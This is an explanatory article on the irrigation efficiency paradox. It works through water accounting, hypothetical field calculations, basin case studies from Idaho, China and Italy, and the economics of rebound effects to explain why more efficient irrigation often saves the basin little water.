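# Precision irrigation and water depletion: when locally optimal automated control worsens system-level outcomes

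## What do irrigation efficiency and water depletion measure?

Irrigation accounts for about 70% of the fresh water that people withdraw worldwide, and much of it never reaches crop roots because canals leak and water evaporates from wet soil or runs off the end of the field. Governments therefore pay farmers to install equipment that delivers water more precisely, but the water saved often does not stay in rivers and aquifers (the water-bearing layers underground that wells tap) as governments expect. A field can become more efficient while its basin, the whole area that drains to one river, loses more water than before. *The paradox of irrigation efficiency* (Grafton, Williams and colleagues, *Science*, 2018) describes this result and is the source of the 70% figure.

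Much of the "wasted" water once seeped or ran back to a river or an aquifer, and somebody else used it.

Most of the evidence on irrigation efficiency and water depletion comes from equipment that people bought and ran themselves, such as sprinklers, drip lines and pumps. Little of it concerns software that decides when to irrigate, some of which is built on AI. Findings about equipment run by farmers therefore can't yet be assumed to hold for automated control.

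### Following the water

When a farm draws on a river, its *withdrawal* is all the water it takes out, including any that later returns. A canal or pipe carries that water to the farm and loses part of it on the way. The water that reaches the field is the *applied water*, which is what most irrigation trials measure.

Some of the water in a field evaporates from wet soil and leaves, and some is transpired by the plants, which lose it as vapour through the same pores that take in carbon dioxide. Hydrologists call the total *evapotranspiration*. Perry, Steduto and colleagues (2009) explain in *Increasing productivity in irrigated agriculture* that the weather limits this total, since it takes about 2.5 megajoules of energy to turn a kilogram of water into vapour. They also stress that a crop's growth rises roughly in line with its transpiration. So a crop that used to go short of water, and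 now gets enough, grows more and sends more water into the air.

A farm's *consumption* is the part of its withdrawal that becomes vapour, which the basin cannot use again. The rest seeps below the roots or runs off the surface. The water that gets back to a stream or an aquifer, including leakage from the canal, is *return flow*.

*Depletion* measures the water lost to other users in the basin. *Basin-Level Use and Productivity of Water* (Molden, Sakthivadivel and Habib, 2001) defines it as any use or removal that leaves water unavailable for further use. The paper lists four ways this can happen: water evaporates (through a plant or otherwise), flows into a sink such as the sea or a salty aquifer, becomes too polluted to use, or ends up inside a product. A *real water saving* is a reduction in depletion, which may or may not result from applying less water.

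A case from Nepal shows how far the two can diverge. A 2016 field study there reported that farmers could cut irrigation by 75%. Kaune, Droogers and colleagues (2025), in *REWAS*, the guide to a spreadsheet tool from the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization, went back over the field's water account for one season:

| Depth of water (mm) | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Rain | 910 | 910 |
| Irrigation | 217 | 54 |
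| Crop transpiration | 720 | 720 |
| Soil evaporation | 43 | 0 |
| Drainage and seepage | 364 | 244 |

Irrigation fell by 163 mm. Of that, 43 mm had been evaporating from the soil, so all of it was saved. The other 120 mm had been draining away, but Kaune and colleagues put the share that downstream users recover at 80%, so only 24 mm of it had been wasted. The real saving was therefore 67 mm, and the remaining 96 mm was water that downstream users had already been recovering.

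Kaune and colleagues express the result as 6%, which is far below 75% partly because the 6% is a share of rain and irrigation together, while the 75% is a share of irrigation alone. Measured against the original 217 mm of irrigation, the real saving is about 31%. That is still well under half of 75%, and it may be an overestimate, because the account assumes no soil evaporation in a field that gets 910 mm of rain.

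### Flood, sprinkler, pivot and drip

In flood irrigation, water runs across the field by gravity. *The irrigation efficiency trap* (Morrisett, Van Kirk and colleagues, 2023), a study of the Henrys Fork watershed in Idaho, reports that one watering takes 12 to 24 hours and that someone must watch the flow and move the tarpaulin dams that steer it. On sandy soil, much of the water sinks past the roots.

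Sprinklers spray water from pressurised pipes. The simplest kind is the hand-line, which workers take apart and carry to a new position every 8 to 24 hours. A centre-pivot is a long sprinkler arm that moves on wheels around a fixed point. It waters a circle, so Morrisett and colleagues could track the spread of pivots by looking for round fields in aerial and satellite pictures. Pivots can cut labour costs by up to 90%, and farmers can run them remotely. Labour was among the main reasons the Idaho farmers gave for switching.

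Drip irrigation releases water through small outlets in tubing that lies beside the plants or underground among the roots. Borgomeo (2026), in *The paradoxes holding back progress on water security*, estimates that around 85–95% of the water taken from the source reaches the crop, far more than with surface methods. That figure measures delivery, not how much of the water then turns to vapour. Perry and colleagues report that drip lines under the soil keep evaporation to a minimum, but that ordinary drip increases it under many tree crops because the lines wet part of the surface so often. They also cite a large Californian study in which crops under well-managed drip transpired somewhat more than before. They compared yields with applied water for 187 tomato fields irrigated by furrows (channels between the rows) and 164 irrigated by drip, all commercial fields with good meters and technical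 support, and concluded that it would be risky to expect major benefits everywhere from switching to drip.

Precision irrigation means using measurements of the soil, crop or weather to decide when, where and how much to water. The term refers more to how these decisions are made than to the hardware, so it includes flood irrigation timed with a soil probe but not a drip system run by the calendar. The *controller* is the software that turns measurements into a decision to irrigate, with or without a person's approval.

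Levelling a field is a low-tech way to deliver water more precisely, and Perry and colleagues describe its effects. On uneven land, the hollows get too much water and the high spots too little. Levelling reduces seepage from the hollows and lets the crop on the high spots transpire more. Both changes benefit the farmer, but return flow falls and consumption rises. Sensors that even out a field's water supply should also reduce return flow and raise consumption, unless they cut evaporation from the soil enough to offset the extra transpiration.

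### Efficiency changes with scale

*Irrigation efficiency* is the fraction of supplied water that a crop uses. Engineers developed such ratios around 1950 and still need them to design canals and fields. But the supply can be measured at the field gate or at the river, and the resulting efficiencies are very different.

Morrisett and colleagues quote official estimates of irrigation efficiency at farm and project scale for Henrys Fork, where withdrawals and return flows have since fallen by nearly the same volume. On farms, evapotranspiration divided by applied water averaged 55% in two of the irrigated districts and 60% in a third between 1980 and 2010. For the whole project, evapotranspiration divided by total withdrawal was 26% between 1979 and 2008. The two figures are consistent because the project figure also includes water lost from the canals, most of which are unlined earth. Dividing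 the project figure by the farm figures suggests that somewhat less than half of the withdrawn water reached a field, although the periods and areas do not match exactly.

Overall irrigation efficiency can be low even where on-farm efficiency is high. For the Elephant Butte Irrigation District, New Mexico State University's *Irrigation Practices vs. Farm Size* gives an on-farm efficiency of 83% and a conveyance efficiency of 54%, which multiply to an overall efficiency of about 45%. Better equipment on those farms could raise the overall figure only a little, because nearly half the water never reaches them.

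It would be natural to suppose that efficiency keeps falling as the area grows. Across a basin it often climbs again, because one farm's return flow is the next farm's supply. IAASTD's *Global Report*, from an international assessment of agricultural science, notes that in dry irrigated regions evapotranspiration is commonly more than 60% of irrigation and rain combined. It can pass 100% where farmers mine an aquifer, since their crops then use up water from earlier years. (Rain is in the denominator here, so these percentages do not compare directly with Idaho's 26%.)

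Reuse also distorts national water statistics. Perry and colleagues found one source that put Egypt's renewable water at 86.8 cubic kilometres a year, although the country's agreed share of the Nile is 55.5 and it gets hardly any rain. The larger figure measured water use, much of which was reuse of the same water.

How much water a basin can save therefore depends on how much of its usable water people have not yet depleted. Molden and colleagues call a basin *closed* when people already deplete all its available water, and *open* when some usable water still flows out. In a closed basin, a farmer who consumes more leaves less for somebody else. They compared four areas in South Asia and found little left to save in Bhakra in India and Chishtian in Pakistan. They found considerable scope for savings in Kirindi Oya, on the Sri Lankan coast, because drainage from the lowest fields runs into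 the ocean. Cutting return flow there saves water for the basin, but the same cut far inland, above an aquifer that other farmers pump, may save none.

### What a field measurement leaves out

*Proxy*, a term from outside hydrology, means a measurable quantity that people optimise in place of the outcome they care about. In irrigation the usual proxy is applied water, which, as Perry and colleagues remark, tends to make new technology look as good as possible. They cite a World Bank project in Yemen whose planners claimed savings of millions of cubic metres from reductions in water use. Nobody had measured consumption under the old equipment or the new, and the land lay over a shallow aquifer, so some of the "saved" water may previously have seeped into the aquifer and supplied another farmer's well.

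An *external effect* is a cost or benefit that falls on someone outside the decision. Return flow is an example because it has no value to the farmer who loses it but does have value to the users and ecosystems that receive it, as Grafton, Perry and Williams, three of the researchers behind the *Science* article, point out in *Confronting the paradox of irrigation efficiency*, a short piece in Atlas of Science. A farmer who stops the loss is acting sensibly, but those users and ecosystems receive less water.

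The *evaluation boundary* is the area, period, people and responses included in a test. In an example from Kaune and colleagues, new equipment produces an apparent water saving of 51% on the field. If the boundary is the whole irrigation system, and the calculation counts only water that neither a crop nor a downstream user would have used, the saving is 10%. In a further scenario, the same equipment serves an area 50% larger. The system saving drops to 4%, while the field saving is still 51% because nothing about the individual field has changed.

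### From coal to river basins

The worry that greater efficiency might increase resource use is older than modern irrigation. In *The Coal Question* (1865), the English economist William Stanley Jevons argued that more economical steam engines had raised Britain's coal consumption by making steam power cheap enough to use for more things. Economists now use the term *rebound effect* when people respond to higher efficiency by using more, which reduces the expected saving. When the rebound exceeds 100% of the expected saving, total use rises, and economists call this the *Jevons paradox*.

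Borgomeo and many others place irrigation in this tradition, but the comparison holds only in part. Jevons's argument depends on people changing their behaviour, and farmers may well do so by planting thirstier crops or watering more land. But unlike the heat lost from an inefficient engine, water lost from an inefficiently irrigated field may be recovered, for example from a neighbour's well. More efficient irrigation can therefore fail to save water even if farmers change only their equipment.

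Hydrologists worked out that physical side over several decades. A 1979 US government report warned that low irrigation efficiency need not mean waste. Seckler (1996), in *The New Era of Water Resources Management*, distinguished "wet" savings, which make more water available in a basin, from "dry" ones, which do not. Molden (1997), in *Accounting for water use and productivity*, proposed a common way to account for water at three levels: the single field or household, the irrigation or supply system, and the basin. Part of Perry's contribution was to argue against the word "efficiency", which sounds like praise. Perry and colleagues prefer to divide water into consumed and non-consumed, then classify the consumption as beneficial or not and the rest as recoverable or not.

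Grafton and colleagues brought this work to a wider audience. Their central claim is that higher irrigation efficiency *rarely* delivers the extra water that governments expect for cities and the environment. Grafton and Williams (2018), writing for a general readership on the day the article came out, went further, saying that higher efficiency will typically *reduce* the water available for other uses. Showing that a programme does damage by increasing depletion takes stronger evidence than showing that it wastes public money by freeing no water.

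Perry and Steduto co-wrote the 2009 paper, the *Science* article and the 2025 guide to REWAS. The agreement among these sources therefore shows a consistent school of thought more than three independent confirmations.

Grafton and colleagues recommend five steps to go with any push for efficiency:

1. Keep physical water accounts from the farm up to the basin, so that anyone can see who gets what, when and where.
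2. Cap withdrawals at a sustainable level, which will often mean limiting the irrigated area too.
3. Put a value on water, including water left in the stream, and check that the public benefits of a subsidy exceed its costs.
4. Assess the risks and uncertainties, above all what higher efficiency will do to inflows and outflows.
5. Find out how irrigators' incentives and behaviour change as their efficiency rises.

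None of this is a reason to reject good equipment. Borgomeo explicitly warns against using the paradox as an excuse to cut back on water conservation, and farmers have sound reasons of their own to want a pivot or a drip line. The cap is the most important measure on the list, and its wording matters. Suppose a farm withdraws 100 units of water and its crops turn 55 of them into vapour. With better equipment, it could withdraw the same 100 and turn 85 into vapour without exceeding a limit on withdrawals. Grafton and Williams call for limits on irrigated area as well as extraction, which partly closes that gap.

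## How can a farm withdraw less water without saving any for the basin?

A farm that grows the same crop on the same land can use better equipment to withdraw much less water and still save the basin very little, as a calculation for a hypothetical field shows.

The field withdraws 100 units of river water at an efficiency, the share of the withdrawal that the crop transpires, of 60%. The crop therefore transpires 60 units, while 10 evaporate without benefiting it and 30 seep or run back to the river. The farmer then installs equipment that is 90% efficient. The crop still needs 60 units, so the withdrawal falls to 60 ÷ 0.9, or 66.7. Suppose half of the 6.7 units the crop does not use evaporates and the other half returns to the river.

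| Units of water | At 60% | At 90% | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Withdrawal | 100 | 66.7 | −33.3 |
| Crop transpiration | 60 | 60 | 0 |
| Other evaporation | 10 | 3.3 | −6.7 |
| Return flow | 30 | 3.3 | −26.7 |
| Depletion | 70 | 63.3 | −6.7 |

The farm now withdraws a third less water, but depletion has fallen by less than a tenth. The farm takes 33.3 fewer units from the river, and 26.7 fewer return downstream. The difference, 6.7 units, is the real water saving, and all of it comes from reduced evaporation.

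### Where the lost water went

How much the basin gains depends on what happened to the 40 units the crop did not use. In every row below, efficiency rises from 60% to 90% and the farm withdraws 33.3 fewer units. After the change, half of the remaining loss in the three mixed cases evaporates, and the rest drains to the same places as before.

| Fate of the 40 units | Depletion before | Depletion after | Real saving |
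|---|---|---|---|
| All return to a usable river or aquifer | 60 | 60 | 0 |
| 10 evaporate, 30 return to a usable river or aquifer | 70 | 63.3 | 6.7 |
| 10 evaporate, 15 return, 15 drain to a salty aquifer | 85 | 65 | 20 |
| 10 evaporate, 30 run into the sea | 100 | 66.7 | 33.3 |
| All 40 evaporate from soil or from drifting spray | 100 | 66.7 | 33.3 |

The same equipment on the same crop can therefore save the basin either nothing or the full 33.3 units, and the farm's meter reading is the same in both cases.

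Sources differ on whether drainage into the unsaturated zone, the ground between the roots and the water table, can be recovered. Howell's *Irrigation Efficiency* lists this zone with the sea and salty sinks as a place where water is beyond recovery. *Impact of Irrigation Technologies on Water Use*, a guide for Nebraska by Heeren, Wilkening and colleagues (2023), treats water there as on its way to an aquifer. Whether the water counts as lost depends partly on how long its users can wait for it to get there.

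Heeren and colleagues also show why the type of equipment matters. Little water evaporates from irrigation furrows, so replacing them with buried drip lines greatly reduces runoff and seepage but probably leaves consumption unchanged. Moving a pivot's sprinklers from the top of the arm to hanging pipes nearer the crop is a much smaller job, but it lowers consumption because fewer droplets evaporate in the air, especially where the air is dry.

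Switching from furrows to overhead sprinklers could increase depletion even if the crop stays the same. For example, a furrow field might withdraw 100 units of water, of which the crop uses 60, 2 evaporate and 38 return to the basin. Sprinklers might need only 75 units, but the crop would still use 60 and 9 would evaporate. Withdrawal would fall by 25 units, while depletion would rise from 62 to 69.

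### Cutting water the crop never used

Precision irrigation also changes how much water farmers apply with equipment they already own. To predict how a cut in irrigation affects the basin, Heeren and colleagues use the *marginal consumptive use ratio*, the change in evapotranspiration divided by a small change in irrigation. At a ratio of 1, each millimetre cut from irrigation reduces evapotranspiration by a millimetre, while at a ratio of 0 the cut reduces only drainage and runoff.

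They illustrate it with measurements from drip-irrigated maize at North Platte, Nebraska. A crop short of water transpires nearly all of any extra water, so the ratio starts at 1. It falls as irrigation increases and reaches 0 once the crop has enough water for a full yield. On their curve for 2005, better scheduling that cuts a season's irrigation from 300 mm to 250 mm does not reduce consumption. Cutting irrigation further, to 200 mm, raises the ratio from 0 to 0.5, so consumption falls a little.

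Field research at two Nebraska sites examined variable-rate irrigation, in which a pivot applies different amounts of water to different parts of a field. For fields that farmers already managed well, the ratio of the reduction in consumption to the reduction in withdrawal ranged from 0.13 to 0.99 and averaged 0.43. At that average, withdrawing 25 mm less would reduce consumption by about 11 mm. Heeren and colleagues would expect a ratio of about zero on a badly managed field.

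This makes it hard for water agencies to free water without reducing harvests. Cuts on the farms with the most excess irrigation free the least water, unless their drainage was going somewhere unusable. The cuts that free the most come from crops already short of water, where less transpiration usually means a smaller harvest, though a crop can sometimes transpire slightly less without losing yield.

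### Return flow arrives late, and in a different place

Water that seeps below a field may take weeks, months or even years to reach a stream (Ferencz and Tidwell, 2022, *Physical Controls on Irrigation Return Flow Contributions to Stream Flow*). According to a summary of their work by PNNL (2023), a US government laboratory, wide valleys with fine sediment release the water fairly evenly all year, while narrow valleys with coarse sediment release most of it in summer and early autumn.

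Delayed return flow can make a new irrigation system look better for the river than it is. Suppose that return flow from the invented field takes a year to reach the river. In the first season after the change, the farm withdraws 33.3 fewer units while the river still receives the 30 units that seeped away the year before, so the river gains the full 33.3 units. A year later, the return flow shrinks to 3.3 units and the gain drops to 6.7. A trial that ended after one season would overstate the lasting benefit fivefold.

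Withdrawing less can also change the timing of a river's flow, even when the annual total hardly changes. Return flow from spring irrigation may reach the river in late summer, when natural flow is low and downstream irrigators most need water. If farmers withdraw less in spring, the river carries more water in spring and less in August.

Who gains and who loses also depends partly on where the farm gets its water and where its return flow went. Between the farm's intake and the point where its return flow used to re-enter, the river carries 33.3 more units, which may be enough to stop that stretch from running dry. If the return flow went to an aquifer instead, the river gains 33.3 units and the aquifer loses 26.7. If the farm had pumped its water from the same aquifer rather than the river, the aquifer would gain 6.7 units.

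Zuidema, Grogan and colleagues (2020), in *Interplay of changing irrigation technologies and water reuse*, found that more efficient irrigation equipment shifted water from the aquifer to the river in a computer model of the upper Snake River basin in Idaho and Wyoming. Farms took less from the river and more water flowed out downstream, but the aquifer fell faster. Even when the researchers simulated deliberately feeding river water into the aquifer, no level of efficiency could both stabilise the aquifer and maintain the flow downstream.

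Decades of flood irrigation raised the aquifer above its natural level, and it is still above that level despite falling since the mid-20th century. More efficient irrigation is partly reversing that rise, an accidental benefit that people now depend on.

### Sprinklers on the Henrys Fork

Morrisett and colleagues reconstructed what happened to the water in the Henrys Fork, a tributary of the upper Snake, as farmers changed equipment. They interviewed 20 irrigators and canal managers in 2022, traced the spread of pivots in aerial and satellite images, and analysed daily flow records from 1978 to 2022. They assume the irrigable area stayed constant because the state had granted no new irrigation rights in decades.

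Morrisett and colleagues calculated return flow, which nobody metered directly, from how much water the river gained along stretches with no significant tributaries. They added back what canals took out and subtracted any groundwater that managers pumped in. The yearly averages below are in millions of cubic metres.

| | 1978–2000 | 2001–2022 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diversion (withdrawal from rivers) | 1,374 | 1,063 | −311 |
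| Gain along the river (mainly return flow) | 322 | 23 | −299 |
| Net withdrawal | 1,052 | 1,041 | −11 |
| Natural flow | 3,234 | 2,738 | −496 |

Lower return flow offset about 96% of the fall in diversion, compared with 80% in the hypothetical field. In 8 of the later years the river lost water to the ground along these stretches, which had not happened in any year before 2001.

In midsummer, the water the river gained along its course fell by about 11 cubic metres a second, while the Henrys Fork at Rexburg now averages 31 at that time of year. The irrigators farthest down the Teton River, a tributary, bore much of the loss because their midsummer rights cover only water that the river gains on its way to them. Trout habitat showed no matching decline, which fits with net withdrawal staying flat.

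According to the interviews, farmers on the sandy Egin Bench used to irrigate from below, by raising the water table until it reached the roots. Around 1980 one farmer switched to sprinklers. The interviewees said this lowered the local water table so far that the old method stopped working for the neighbours, who then had to convert too.

How much of the change did sprinklers cause? The timing fits. On the Egin Bench, pivots spread from 22% of irrigated land in 1988 to 73% in 2000, just as diversions were falling, and both trends then levelled off. But Morrisett and colleagues had no comparable valley without sprinklers, and several other things changed as well:

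- Natural flow was 15% lower in the later period. Their statistical models allow for this and still find a decline in diversion, so drier years alone don't explain it.
- Diversion dropped abruptly in 2001, a year of severe drought, and they could not establish why.
- Winter diversion fell too. Farmers use that water for livestock and other purposes besides irrigation, so sprinklers are not an obvious cause.
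- Pipes replaced most of the canals in one district. This also reduces both diversion and seepage, but it has nothing to do with how farmers water their fields.
- They did not measure groundwater pumping over time. From statewide data they estimate that annual pumping was only about 24 million cubic metres higher in 2022 than in 1978, far too little to account for the lost return flow.

The images cannot distinguish flooded fields from those with sprinklers that move in straight lines. The interviewees, whom the researchers found through a local conservation group and by referral, can explain why people switched but not how much water each change accounts for. Sprinklers probably caused a large part of the fall in return flow, but this evidence is not enough to calculate how much.

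It is also unclear whether crops consumed more water. Net withdrawal includes both the water that became vapour and the water that flowed underground into the regional aquifer. Crops turned only about 350 million cubic metres of irrigation water a year into vapour, around a third of the total, so a change in one part could have been offset by a change in the other, leaving the total flat. Regional studies suggest that less water now leaves underground, and Morrisett and colleagues argue from this that consumption rose. They write in their discussion that it "may have" increased and in their conclusion that it has, but the evidence supports only the weaker claim. Some interviewees also said that efficient irrigation let them harvest an extra crop, so the crops were not strictly fixed.

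The better-supported finding is that a 23% cut in diversion left almost no extra water in the river at the bottom of the valley.

### An oasis in north-west China

In a dry oasis, drainage may sustain unfarmed land. *Does water-saving irrigation truly conserve water?* (Zhao, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) compiles water accounts for an oasis region in north-west China at field and regional scale. Over 20 years, irrigation fell by about 1,013 cubic metres per hectare, or a depth of 101 mm. Soil evaporation fell on 80.4% of the cropland, so some of the saving in those fields was real.

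Consumption across the region nevertheless rose because farmers expanded the irrigated area, so the regional total is a poor test of return flow alone. The drop in drainage is still relevant, because drainage had been washing salt out of the soil and feeding the desert plants around the oasis. As it declined, groundwater fell along the desert edge and the vegetation deteriorated. The Chinese Academy of Sciences (2025), in *Study Uncovers Paradox of Water-saving Technologies in Arid Regions*, blames drip irrigation for reducing drainage and says the reduction makes it harder for the oasis to get rid of salt. The expansion of farmland may also have lowered the groundwater, and its effect is hard to separate from that of drip irrigation.

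The desert plants in this case transpire drainage water, so their death would count as a real water saving for the basin in an account that treats all water lost as vapour as depletion. Perry and colleagues distinguish beneficial from non-beneficial consumption, but that helps only if whoever draws up the account counts desert vegetation as a benefit.

More drainage isn't always better, though. A study of an oasis in China's Tarim basin, *Groundwater dynamics under water-saving irrigation and implications for sustainable water management* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2014), describes a moderate water table as the goal because a shallow one also does serious harm. When groundwater lies close to the surface, it can rise through the soil and evaporate, leaving its salt behind.

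### Drip and drought on the Po plain

In parts of northern Italy, farmers flood their fields with river water from centuries-old canals, and much of it sinks into the aquifer. In *Changes in irrigation practices may deplete aquifers faster and more severely* (2026), Redaelli, Bonomi and colleagues compared how a drought and a switch to drip irrigation would affect that aquifer. They built a groundwater model of the plain around the Oglio River and calibrated it to conditions from 2015 to 2017. In the upper plain, where farmers irrigate with river water, return flow supplied about 83% of the recharge from the surface and rain the rest.

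They then reran 2016 and 2017 under two scenarios. The drought scenario imposed the severe conditions of 2022 on both years, with less rain, less river water for irrigation and more pumping. The drip scenario reduced the share of irrigation water that reaches the aquifer from 20–40% to 10% and changed nothing else. The table compares both with the original simulation. The yearly storage figures are calculated from the losses Redaelli and colleagues report for each part of the plain.

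| Compared with the original simulation | Drought | Drip |
|---|---|---|
| Extra loss of stored groundwater, year 1 (m³ a day) | 247,000 | 181,000 |
| Extra loss of stored groundwater, year 2 (m³ a day) | −13,000 | 96,000 |
| Sum of the two years | 234,000 | 277,000 |
| Flow from lowland springs, year 1 | −36% | −29% |
| Flow from lowland springs, year 2 | −51% | −54% |

Over the two years, drip damaged the aquifer about 18% more than the drought did. In the first year, the drought did more damage across the whole area, although drip already did more in the upper plain. Drip did more damage in the second year partly because 2017 was already dry, so imposing a drought on it changed little. The ranking might differ with other starting years.

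The seasonal results are clearer. Groundwater in the upper plain normally rises in summer, when farmers irrigate. It still rose during the drought, though by less. Under drip irrigation, the summer rise disappeared and the water table kept falling.

Redaelli and colleagues present the scenarios as a test of the aquifer's sensitivity, not as a forecast. Their drip scenario does not model changes in evapotranspiration or farmers' behaviour, nor does it leave extra water in the river when farms need less. In the invented field, this would mean counting the 26.7 units missing from return flow but not the 33.3 units that the farm stops withdrawing. The scenario therefore tests the effect on the aquifer but cannot show whether the whole basin loses water. The drought scenario may also be too mild, because it keeps underground inflow from the Alps at its normal level.

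Measurements support the central role of return flow. *Intensive irrigation buffers groundwater declines in key European breadbasket* (Carlson, Massari and colleagues, 2025) combines satellite measurements of gravity, which varies slightly with the mass of stored water, with records from more than 1,000 wells between 2002 and 2022. Groundwater in irrigated parts of Lombardy peaks in September, near the end of the irrigation season, while in an unirrigated area north of Milan it peaks in February, after the winter rain. Water reaches the aquifer in the upper plain within days to weeks, so the September peak more likely comes from irrigation than from spring snowmelt.

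The unirrigated area also lost more water in dry periods. Between 2002 and 2007, it lost more than the rest of Lombardy's upper plain by the equivalent of a layer of water over 0.6 metres deep across the land. Carlson and colleagues attribute the difference to irrigation because the geology is similar, but the unirrigated area is close to a large city and may differ in other ways, such as how much water its towns pump.

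Caschetto, Sacchi and colleagues (2025) used chemical tracers to estimate that return flow contributes a median of 64.4% of recharge in irrigated areas (*Surface-water-irrigation return flow dominates groundwater recharge, groundwater age and nitrate dynamics*). The three Po studies share some researchers but use quite different methods. A separate group, Gharsallah, Cazzaniga and colleagues (2026), also found that irrigation losses are an important source of recharge, but cautioned that sparse water-table data limit their estimates (*Traditional Irrigation in the Po Plain*).

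However, as the Alps provide less snowmelt, farmers in the Po plain may turn to wells. Carlson and colleagues point out that efficient irrigation might then be essential to protect the aquifer, since farms would be pumping from it instead of refilling it with river water.

### What less return flow is good for

When less water drains through a fertilised field, it usually washes out less nitrate. Heeren and colleagues count this among the benefits of withdrawing less water, even where consumption stays the same. Better water application can also reduce runoff on slopes and prevent yield losses from overwatering. Where drainage is salty, reducing it can protect the river that receives it.

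Withdrawing less water also saves energy on farms that pump it. In the invented field, pumping a third less water would take roughly a third less energy if the depth and pressure stayed the same. But a farm that replaces gravity-fed flooding with pressurised sprinklers may use more energy, because it has to pressurise the water.

The benefit for nitrate depends on whether one measures the amount leaving the field or the concentration in the aquifer. On the Po plain, Caschetto and colleagues found that nitrate concentrations in groundwater rose with the share of recharge that came from return flow, up to a share of about 60%. Above that, they fell by 7.2 milligrams per litre for every further 10% of recharge, because large volumes of irrigation water diluted the nitrate and flushed it out. The study compared different places, not the same place before and after a change of equipment, but it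 suggests that in the most heavily irrigated areas, a switch to drip could wash less nitrate out of the fields and still raise its concentration in the groundwater, at least for some years.

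## Why might farmers use the water that efficiency frees?

The invented field saved its basin 6.7 units of water because the farmer kept growing the same crop on the same land and left 33.3 units in the river. Farmers often buy the equipment for reasons other than leaving water in the river. *Basin impacts of irrigation water conservation policy* (Brinegar and Ward, 2009) drew on interviews with growers in southern New Mexico's Elephant Butte Irrigation District. Most of those who had switched from flood to drip irrigation wanted higher yields and lower non-water costs.

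### Uses for spare water

The simplest use is to water the same crop more fully. Farmers who are short of water often give a crop less than it needs for a full yield, a practice called *deficit irrigation*. Brinegar and Ward report that this is common on flooded fields in the Elephant Butte district. Drip irrigation delivers more of the applied water to the roots, so the crop transpires more and yields more. A farm adviser quoted in ENN's news report *"Efficient" Irrigation Tool May Deplete More Water* says that California almond growers have needed some 15–20% more water while average yields nearly doubled. IFPRI, a food-policy research institute, points out that better control can itself encourage farmers to use more water.

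Farmers can also switch to crops that need more water. Casado Pérez (2016) explains in a law article, *Inefficient Efficiency*, that almonds sell for a high price but need more water than the crops previously grown in the same areas. A farmer can leave a vegetable field unplanted in a drought, but almond trees need water every year, so this switch also makes demand harder to cut later.

Farmers can use the spare water to irrigate more land. The hypothetical field now needs 66.7 units, so the 33.3 units saved can irrigate an additional area half its size.

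Some of that land may have been too poor to irrigate before. Suppose that only a third of the flood water on a sandy field stays within reach of the roots, and a pivot raises that share to 85%. The farmer then needs about 60% less water for the same crop, compared with a third less on the field in the earlier example. Pivots help most where the soil holds water worst, so they can make it worthwhile to farm fields that were too poor for flood irrigation.

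Efficient equipment can also keep wells in use for longer. As an aquifer falls, each unit of water costs more to lift and wells usually deliver less per minute. The OECD reports that falling water levels and rising energy costs led many farmers over the Ogallala, a vast aquifer under the US Great Plains, to replace surface irrigation with pivots, low-pressure sprinklers and buried drip lines. A well too weak to flood a field may still supply a drip line. The farmer might then pump less each year but take more from the aquifer in total, because without the new equipment the well would have gone out of use with water still in the ground. Comparing annual pumping before and after the switch would not show this increase.

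### Cheaper useful water

Economists can treat several of these choices as responses to a lower price. Suppose water costs *p* per unit withdrawn and the crop transpires a share *e* of it. Each unit the crop transpires then costs *p/e*. Raising *e* from 0.6 to 0.9 cuts that cost by a third, even though *p* has not changed.

How much more of it the farmer wants depends on the *price elasticity of demand*, written ε. This is roughly the percentage by which demand falls when the price rises by 1%. If ε is the same at every price, then

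useful water = *A* × (*p/e*)^(−ε)

where *A* is a constant that reflects such things as the farm's size and the value of its crops. With *p* fixed, crop consumption therefore varies as *e*^ε. To get that much useful water, the farmer has to withdraw the same amount divided by *e*, so withdrawal varies as *e*^(ε − 1).

Crop consumption rises with efficiency whenever ε is above 0, but withdrawal rises only if ε is above 1. When ε is between 0 and 1, greater efficiency leads a farmer to take less water from the river, but the crops consume more.

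The table applies this to the invented field, still assuming that, after the change, half of the water the crop does not use evaporates and half returns to the river.

| | Withdrawal | Crop transpiration | Depletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before, at 60% efficiency | 100 | 60 | 70 |
| After, ε = 0 | 66.7 | 60 | 63.3 |
| After, ε = 0.1 | 69.4 | 62.5 | 66.0 |
| After, ε = 0.3 | 75.3 | 67.8 | 71.5 |
| After, ε = 0.5 | 81.6 | 73.5 | 77.6 |
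| After, ε = 1 | 100 | 90 | 95 |

At an elasticity of 0.3, withdrawal falls by about 25% while depletion rises by about 2%. Depletion exceeds its old level once the elasticity passes roughly 0.25, because the extra transpiration is then greater than the fall in evaporation.

The size of the rebound also depends on whether it is measured in withdrawal or depletion. At ε = 0.3, the farm's water meter shows withdrawal falling by 24.7 units instead of the expected 33.3, a modest rebound of 26%. The basin's accounts show depletion rising by 1.5 units instead of falling by the expected 6.7, a rebound of 123% and therefore a Jevons paradox.

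The elasticity threshold of 0.25 applies only to this field. Depletion would rise at any elasticity above 0 if all the unused water had returned to a usable river or aquifer, but only at an elasticity above 1 if it had all evaporated, because depletion would then equal withdrawal. In the mixed case from the previous section, where 10 units evaporated, 15 returned and 15 drained to a salty aquifer, the threshold is about 0.66.

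In *Irrigation water demand*, Scheierling, Loomis and Young (2006) compared 24 US studies and found a mean elasticity of 0.48, with long-run values likely to be higher. Parras (2025), an economist at the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization, gives a usual range of about 0.1 to 0.6. At these elasticities, better equipment should normally reduce withdrawal, but it should often raise depletion where most of the water that crops didn't use previously returned to rivers or aquifers.

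However, such studies usually estimate how withdrawal responds to the price of water, which is not quite the same as ε. When water prices rise, some farmers buy better equipment, so they withdraw less water while their crops use as much as before. An estimate that includes this response, as long-run estimates are likely to, will overstate ε and therefore the rebound. To avoid this problem, Scheierling, Young and Cardon (2004), in *Determining the Price-Responsiveness of Demands for Irrigation Water Deliveries versus Consumptive Use*, modelled demand for delivered water and demand for consumption separately for farms in north-eastern Colorado.

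### Where the formula breaks down

A crop can use only so much water, however low the price, so its demand for water cannot have a constant elasticity. In *Impacts of irrigation efficiency improvement on water use, water consumption*, Berbel, Gutiérrez-Martín and Expósito built a model in which yield stops rising once the crop has all the water it needs. They used figures typical of maize in a Mediterranean climate and assumed limited land and unlimited water. When water for a fully irrigated crop cost about 1% of the income from that crop, switching from furrow to drip irrigation cut withdrawals by about 35% but hardly changed consumption. Raising the cost to 10% made little further difference. They attribute the rebound to more land, different crops, market forces and farm policy, rather than to efficiency itself.

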